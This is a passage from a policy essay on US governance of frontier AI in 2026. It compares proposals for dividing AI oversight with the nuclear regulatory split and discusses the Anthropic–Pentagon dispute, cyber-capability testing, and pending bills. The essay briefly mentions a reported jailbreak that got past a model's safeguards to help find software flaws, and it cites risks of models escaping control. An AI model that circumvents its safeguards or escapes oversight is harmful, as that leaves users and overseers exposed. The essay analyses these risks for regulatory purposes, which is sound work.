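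On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

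On November 20, Michael still said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His description of the terms is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

#### Who controls a model the military has bought?

The two courts reached opposite results, but their findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude that is already running on the military's systems, though it decides how to train the next version. The department can therefore separate its copy from everyone else's and still depend on the company for improvements.

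This dependence is a reasonable worry for a military buyer. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. But the department could have dealt with that by buying from another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the appeals court's reasoning might also apply to a logistics company that refused to send unprotected employees into a war zone.

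### The case for a separate military AI

Some critics want the military to stop relying on commercial models. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about dangerous AI has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglected how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

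Khlaaf, West and Whittaker conclude, for two main reasons, that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial models. The first is that commercial models contain personal data that can help someone find and target people, and adversaries can use them for this too because they are so widely available. The second is that armed forces that adopt commercial models give their enemies new ways to attack military systems.

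Both sides of the Anthropic dispute have given reasons for the military to train its own models. Anthropic said its general-purpose model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government said it could not trust a model whose maker might restrict or change it. If the military trained its own models, it could test them for its own purposes and would not have to negotiate over their use.

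Building a separate military model seems quite practical for one narrow task, such as recognizing vehicles in aerial photographs. A separate general-purpose model would be much harder. The government would need its own chips and researchers, and it would have to pay for the whole training run without commercial sales to help cover the cost. The result would probably lag behind the best commercial models. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker could fairly answer that dependability matters more in a weapon than frontier capability.

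However, even a successful military program would leave the commercial models unchanged. They could still find flaws in software, and adversaries could still use them for surveillance, even if the army had stopped using them. By contrast, if the government keeps highly enriched uranium out of a power plant, the plant's fuel cannot make a bomb.

Claude Gov is a more modest separation. Monitoring on the ordinary version of Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The military gets some privacy and a model less likely to block its work, without having to train one from scratch.

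Civilian agencies can need such a version too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, whose limits blocked some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Disease researchers may have good reasons to ask questions that a company would not want its model to answer for just anyone, so it does not always make sense to decide access by whether a user is military or civilian.

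### Can regulators count chips instead?

Nobody can keep track of model weights, so several of the proposals Hatz reviewed would control advanced chips, much as governments control bomb material. The supply chain for these chips is concentrated, and training a frontier model takes a cluster of thousands of them. Daley, who focuses on agreements between the United States and China, adds that such a cluster also needs a lot of power and cooling. Inspectors could find it and ask its owners for records of its use.

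Regulators could therefore count chips, which are scarce, but a count would not separate civilian from weapons work as enrichment levels help to do for uranium. It can show that a company has trained a large model, but not what the model is for. A limit on computing power would also become outdated as developers learned to get more from the same chips. Some models gain new abilities from additional computing after training, so a regulator who watched only training would miss those abilities. And if an inspector discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model, it is too late to stop the model from spreading.

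Monitoring chips might be more useful to a domestic regulator than to a treaty inspector. Daley worries that records of chip use would reveal military and commercial secrets to a rival power, and that governments would therefore withhold the records. An American agency could demand the records by law and protect them, as the NRC protects the security plans of nuclear plants. It could then learn who was training the largest models, even if it could not tell which were civilian and which were military.

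Civilian and military nuclear work also overlap. A licensed power plant makes tritium for warheads, private factories produce naval fuel under NRC licenses, and the weapons laboratories have long done civilian energy research. The division has lasted despite this overlap, so an AI division would not have to be perfect to be worthwhile.

When nuclear technology crosses between civilian and military use, the crossing involves a particular plant or material, and Congress or an agency can make a rule for it. With a general-purpose AI model, the crossing happens whenever a military office uses a commercial product, possibly thousands of times a day.

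### Which parts of AI work can be divided

| Part of the work | Can it be divided? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Yes, though compliance is hard to check | Laws and contracts can forbid particular uses |
| Access | Yes | A company can check customers before giving them a less restricted version |
| Data | Mostly | The military can keep classified data on its own systems, but personal data already in a commercial model is hard to remove |
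| Deployments | Yes | The military can run its own copy under different rules |
| Weights | No | The same weights can serve every customer, and anyone who holds them can copy them |
| Training | Only by paying for a second program | One training run produces abilities for both kinds of use |
| Talent | Hardly | Both kinds of use depend on the same researchers |

Uses are the most important of the parts that can be divided, and the hardest to police. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to restrict how people use AI than who may have it. They admit that this usually means responding after the damage is done. The Anthropic contract had the same weakness, because the company had no direct way to find out if the military broke its terms. Someone would need the right to inspect the military's records, and the department is unlikely to give a supplier that right.

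The government could hire its own researchers, but it would have to compete for them with the companies that make the commercial models. Some of those researchers have strong views about military work. Employees of two of Anthropic's competitors, Google and OpenAI, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

The comparison with nuclear power fails most clearly for training. If training leaves a dangerous flaw in a model, the versions used by a bank and an air force may both have it. An accident at a plutonium plant, by contrast, does not damage the fuel in a commercial reactor.

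## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States now

No federal agency licenses AI models. Developers decide when to release them, and the government tests a model before release only if its developer agrees. Most of the current arrangements come from orders and memoranda that President Trump signed in 2026, which he or a later President could change without a vote in Congress.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models.

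| Function | Who does it in late 2026 | Legal authority | Where the AEC's equivalent went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The White House and several departments, with the Super Intelligence Force coordinating | Presidential orders | ERDA |
| Testing | CAISI, and the NSA and others for classified cyber tests | Agreements with developers, and Executive Order 14409 | NRC, which got its own safety research office |
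| Designating dangerous models | The NSA's director | Executive Order 14409 | NRC for licensed plants, ERDA for its own |
| Release decisions | The developer, though Commerce can restrict foreign access | No license required, but export control law applies | NRC |
| Military use | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Their existing powers, contracts and the memorandum of June 5 | ERDA, which made weapons for the armed forces |
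| Incident response | No single body: CISA, Treasury and Justice each do part | Executive Order 14409 and existing law | NRC for licensed plants, ERDA for its own |

The biggest difference from nuclear power is that a developer can release a frontier model while the government is still testing it, whereas a utility needs a license before it can operate a reactor.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump called off the first signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22.

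In the final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which roughly means how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They consult the Commerce Department and White House advisers.
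2. The NSA's director determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

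The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and release it to the public weeks later, the government could start testing it on August 2.

A developer whose model the NSA designates has no new legal duty under the order, because Trump specified that the section did not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance". He argued that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden the industry with regulation. By contrast, people generally need a license to possess a material that the law classes as special nuclear material.

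The order's definition also covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also found no specific funding for some of the work. For instance, the order created a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but the Treasury had not asked Congress to fund it.

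#### A secret framework

The administration finished the testing framework by early August but did not publish it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Other developers do not have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to release the results.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

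The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train a model to do well on those tests. But the government could still publish who conducts a review, what a developer has to provide and what happens if the testers find a serious problem. The NRC does much the same with its design basis threat.

The choice of the NSA is also partly reasonable. The agency's experts on computer attacks can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what foreign hackers can do. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use the abilities it is judging. The AEC had a similar conflict when it set safety rules for plants whose plutonium it needed.

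### What is left for CAISI

Before the June order, CAISI was the government's main tester of unreleased models, but it had no power to demand them. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic allowed its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to get access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI also published assessments of what models could do.

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried it out, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said CAISI was still testing models internally. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement of new work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

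The same people described a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in judging models. Some other officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI's powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

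By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. The White House had forced out one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

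Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money.

The accounts of private instructions rely on anonymous sources, but the halt in publishing was visible enough that members of Congress asked about it in August. A short pause made sense while officials decided which findings would help attackers, but continuing it is harder to justify months after they finished the framework. In 1971 the AEC kept quiet about cooling tests that had gone badly. There is no sign that CAISI has similar results to hide, but people outside the government have no way to check.

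### Military use and nuclear risks

On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. He told them to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. They must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

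As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can make exceptions for up to a year. Trump set these terms while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude.

The administration justifies the memorandum in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) by saying that earlier policy slowed the adoption of AI and left the military dependent on single suppliers. In May the Defense Department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, which should make any one company easier to replace.

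Safety checks stay inside the agencies that use the models. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write standard testing methods, the Defense Department revises its own directive on autonomous weapons, and commanders are responsible for obeying the law. Some of the rules are in a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

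The military regulates its own use of AI, as DOE regulated its own nuclear weapons plants. The military has one better incentive than DOE had, because it buys the models and can reject a faulty one without admitting a mistake of its own. That helps more with a model that fails in battle than with one that works well but invades Americans' privacy, which the agency using it might not regard as a fault.

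The memorandum also gives DOE several jobs, such as helping to plan secure computing centers. DOE and other agencies can offer willing companies joint red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These exercises could test whether a model gives help with nuclear weapons, but Trump did not specifically tell DOE or NNSA to test commercial models for that danger. His June 2 order does not mention DOE.

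This omission is strange because NNSA's weapons laboratories are the obvious place for such tests. A civilian tester could ask a model how to build a bomb but might not know whether the answer was right. The laboratories' experts would know, but like CAISI, they would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in his order, his administration led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the administration ordered it to cut off access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

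The directive was based on export control law. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a U.S. official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued it, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export rules for AI, like those for nuclear technology, can cover foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic's public statement cited "national security authorities" but named no statute or regulation.

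The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that reportedly let users get Fable 5's help finding weaknesses in software. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports Anthropic's reply. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find similar flaws without a jailbreak, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

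Anthropic also said that American agencies, Britain's AI safety institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, some of them in the weeks before release. So the voluntary tests did not protect the company from a sudden order afterward.

The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1, less than three weeks after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained the controls. He also notes that the Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the order of events is not evidence that the label led to the controls.

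Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and the government may have known something it could not publish. Even so, export control was a poor fit for the stated danger, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, and they lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut the models down for everyone. Officials may have chosen export control because it was a power they already had.

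Anthropic lost its product for weeks, and officials published no reasons. The NRC must publish its reasons when it refuses a nuclear export. A licensing system would have restricted Anthropic more in ordinary times, but it could have required officials to state what was wrong and what would fix it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord under which companies are to strengthen their internal controls and accept outside safety audits. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the accord was separate from his order that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence" in most of their documents.

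Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chairman. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

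The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

The White House had not published the group's charter by mid-October, but journalists obtained a copy. The charter gives industry the main responsibility for managing AI's risks. According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the group is to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and it may consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and jailbreaks. Such a review would be useful. Trump's June 5 memorandum defined "AI incident response", but the published text never uses the term again.

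#### Two aims, as at the AEC

Trump said in the announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, that the Force would keep the United States ahead of other countries in AI while also looking after Americans' interests and making their lives better. Congress gave the AEC two similar aims in 1954.

But the Force can only advise, not issue licenses, so it can't repeat the AEC's mistake with Fermi 1. It could still give the President one-sided advice, because the same officials must work out both how to keep the country ahead and whether to restrain the companies that put it ahead.

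Clayton argues that the two aims support each other. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, because a lead would leave the country better able to deal with dangers, particularly from its adversaries, he said. His argument has some merit, since the United States can't put safeguards on a model that China builds, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular American model is safe to release. The AEC's race with the Soviet Union made its officials more willing to postpone such questions.

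The administration also argues that developers understand their models best and should be responsible for them. Bessent said in October that "the people at the labs" had to accept that responsibility, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Developers need to be responsible, but utilities are responsible for their reactors too, and the NRC still inspects them.

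Democrats in Congress object mainly that the Force has no legal foundation. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan says the effort lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asks whether it will protect anyone or is mainly public relations. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael treats AI safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

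Ferguson's role as a vice chair partly addresses Toh's point, because he runs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. But he is the only one of the four leaders who runs a regulator, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can dismiss him at will.

Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with the industry, and he has cited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve as models. He led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions that led to over $10 billion in penalties and repayments. That enforcement gave companies a reason to take the SEC's views seriously, but AI developers don't yet have a similar reason to listen to the Force.

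The charter allows the President's team to extend the Force or move its functions to a government agency. If that agency also received power over releases, it would have the conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974 unless it gave up the job of keeping the country ahead.

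## Proposals for dividing AI oversight, tested against the nuclear case

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, although members of both parties had written bills. The plans differ most over where to put the regulator. Some people want a new commission like the NRC, others would give the work to DOE or the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration relies mainly on security agencies.

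### A new commission

The plan closest to the NRC comes from Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. The commission could investigate and fine companies, require regular reports, write rules, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and State in some cases.

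Sunstein calls these notes preliminary and leaves open whether companies should need a license. That choice matters more than the number of commissioners. A company applying for a license has to show its model is safe enough, whereas a commission with only emergency powers has to learn about a dangerous model in time and then prove the danger itself.

He would like the commission to be independent of the President but doubts that Congress can still arrange this after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He suggests instead that the President publicly promise not to fire members without cause. Such a promise would give members little protection, since the White House broke a similar one within weeks when Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the NRC.

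Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also want strong central oversight, but their model is the AEC. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that a country facing a great-power rival needs clear federal rules that encourage commercial development. They point to the 1954 Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies under a single federal regulator.

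Their case for federal rules is reasonable, since a company can't easily train a different model for each state. But federal rules don't require the 1954 arrangement, because the NRC has regulated civilian reactors nationwide since 1975 without the AEC's duty to promote them. Their claim that the 1954 framework let the country develop commercial and military nuclear technology "safely and securely" also has a large exception in the weapons plants.

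### Approval before training

The plans in Congress deal mostly with models that already exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that a regulator eventually approve the largest training runs before they start. The company would submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, as a nuclear plant operator does for its plant. After training, the regulator would use independent tests to decide whether the company could release the model.

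Between the two approvals, the company would have to protect the model's weights from theft, and auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centers were using their chips. One proposed way to monitor this use is to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The challenges would not show the auditor what the chip was computing. Governments could stop a company from accumulating advanced chips if it refused oversight.

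Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because so few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the main international list of nuclear exports have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

He would add three international institutions: an agency to harmonize and monitor national rules, an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and a joint project that the United States and its allies would run with companies to train frontier models.

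Belfield's two approvals resemble the AEC's construction permit and operating license, and they have the same weakness, because by the second decision the company might have spent billions of dollars relying on the first. Still, a regulator that reviews a model only at release is too late if someone steals it during training. The joint project would also give the allied governments a stake in the models, so whoever approved the models would need to be outside the project.

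The plan assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be far weaker if they didn't.

### The Energy Department bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that DOE, a successor to the AEC, run a testing program for advanced AI. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give DOE 90 days to set up the program, which would include some classified testing. It would cover anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (basic computer calculations). Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer who released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day.

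DOE would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days. It would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under the bill, a developer that has taken part in the tests and supplied what DOE asked for can release its model even if the tests went badly. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrongly describes the bill as requiring DOE's approval before release, and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

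Ball's worry still has some basis, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and DOE would decide what information it needed. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the result a de facto regulatory scheme and says the bill provides no new money. DOE could therefore delay any model, including a safe one, but would have no power to refuse a model because it was dangerous.

DOE has the experts. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier bill that never became law, counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at DOE's 17 laboratories. But the bill also described DOE as having a leading role in "making the most of the potential" of AI. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal, an agency with its own use for AI would test it for safety, which is close to the arrangement Congress ended for civilian reactors in 1974.

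The senators have not moved the program to another department. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they asked congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on the same text.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill would give oversight to the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a first draft in June 2026 that put oversight in CAISI, the department's small testing office. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget.

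The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would give most of the oversight work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. A developer's duties would depend on its size.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
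| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Register, publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | The same test, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed private verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The bill requires verifiers to be licensed but developers only to register. Verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that the model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping control.

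If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A final order must include written reasons, and every order must state what would end it. These requirements would be a clear improvement on the unexplained controls the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June.

The bill could quickly become outdated because it would let the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would have to ask Congress for authority over them.

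*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The sponsors had split the June draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

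The new majority has not settled who in Congress should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the contest to lead the Democrats. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a warning about that idea, because a committee with sole charge of a technology can become its advocate.

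### Anthropic's draft and the Senate Democrats

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, submit them to independent evaluation and publish the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of roughly the size specified in the FRONTIER Act, but only with a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

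A judge could protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it, and Anthropic has reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the judge would have to assess a technical and perhaps secret danger while the model stayed in use. The NRC can order a dangerous plant to shut down immediately and defend the order afterward. A compromise would let the government suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension.

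Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called in October for enforceable federal safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026). Her plan is only a framework, but the Hawley and Blumenthal bill is before the same committee, which her party will control from January.

Three other Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* presents the bill as part of a push for stronger federal oversight.

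### Five questions for three designs

The nuclear case suggests five questions to ask about any of these plans. The table applies them to Sunstein's commission, the FRONTIER Act and the current NSA-led process under Executive Order 14409.

| Question | Sunstein's commission | FRONTIER Act | NSA in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the regulator apart from promotion? | Yes, if Congress gives it no promotional work | No, since Commerce also promotes American business | Partly, but the NSA may want to use the abilities it tests for |
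| What rule decides who needs permission? | Undecided | Nobody needs permission to release a model, and duties depend on computing power, revenue and spending | Nobody needs permission, and the NSA's director designates models by cyber ability |
| Who checks government and military systems? | Sunstein names nobody | Mostly the agencies that use them | The agencies that use them |
| How does classified threat knowledge reach the regulator? | Through consultation with other departments | Through the Secretary, while private verifiers do most of the assessing | The NSA already has it |
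| Who can overrule the regulator? | Courts, and in practice a President who can fire members | The Secretary, whom the President can fire | The President, and a developer can also decline to take part |

The Commerce Department already has conflicting roles, because it promotes American exports and also controls the dangerous ones, including advanced chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including some companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms, though none had shipped. The administration had decided to allow such sales, so the department was carrying out the President's policy. A commission whose members he could fire might also have approved them, but it would not have had the job of promoting exports.

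All three designs are weakest on the government's own systems. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not suspend a model because of how the army lawfully used it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill applies to any "person" but doesn't define the word, and courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of "person" expressly included federal agencies other than the AEC.

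Congress could fill part of this gap without giving a civilian regulator control over the military. It could create a board modeled on the safety board for the weapons plants, with security-cleared experts who inspect military AI systems and send the Defense Secretary recommendations that he must answer. The board would also need a way to keep working when seats were empty.

Classified knowledge is a problem mainly for the FRONTIER Act. Its conditions for licensing a verifier cover independence and technical skill but do not mention security clearances. A verifier might find that a model could attack a water system but not know whether foreign hackers could already do the same. The Under Secretary would need a staff like the NRC's to turn intelligence reports into requirements that verifiers could use.

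### One model, three regulators

Suppose that on March 1 a company finishes a model that can break into power grid control systems. The company has earned $9 billion and spent $15 billion on AI in the past three years. It wants to sell a restricted version to the public on April 15, and the Defense Department wants an unrestricted copy by March 15.

**The commission.** If Congress gave Sunstein's commission the power to license releases, the company would apply, and the commission would ask the NSA and the Defense Department what they know about the threat. The process would then stall over the military's copy of the model. A license covering every customer would make the Defense Department wait for a civilian agency, which few Presidents would accept for long. If the military were exempt, as it is for its reactors, it could have the model on March 15 whatever the commission decided.

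An exemption would be tolerable if it covered only the military's use. The commission could still require the company to protect the weights from theft, much as the NRC licenses the factories that make fuel for naval reactors but not the reactors themselves.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company counts as very large, so it has a private verifier. It can give the military its copy of the model on March 15 by sending the Under Secretary a confidential report. It can delay publishing that report until it first releases the model outside confidential arrangements like this one.

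Suppose the verifier decides on March 20 that its last favorable assessment no longer holds. It has until March 27 to tell the Under Secretary and the company. The company then has seven days to answer the verifier, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on the answer. The company must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of getting the warning. That deadline could fall as late as April 17, two days after the public release.

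The bill's penalties for very large developers cover missed reports and denied access, but not a refusal to follow the verifier's advice. If the verifier thinks a catastrophic risk is imminent, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The Secretary could suspend the public version and leave the military's copy running.

It is unclear how near a disaster would have to be before the government could act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of private verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill may already allow this, because it defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm is near. A company would probably dispute that reading in court.

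**The NSA.** Under the current order, the company can choose to give the government the model on March 1. If the testing takes the full 30 days, trusted partners such as power companies get the model on March 31 and have about two weeks to find and fix weaknesses before the public release. This early access is the best feature of the current process, and Congress could add it to either of the others.

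But the NSA cannot stop the release on April 15, even if the tests go badly. Officials would have to persuade the company or turn to another law, as they did with export controls in June. The NSA is also part of the department that wants the unrestricted copy. Its cybersecurity staff would want power companies to fix every weakness the model found, while its hackers might want to keep some secret for use against foreign grids that run the same software.

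### Speed, expertise and capture

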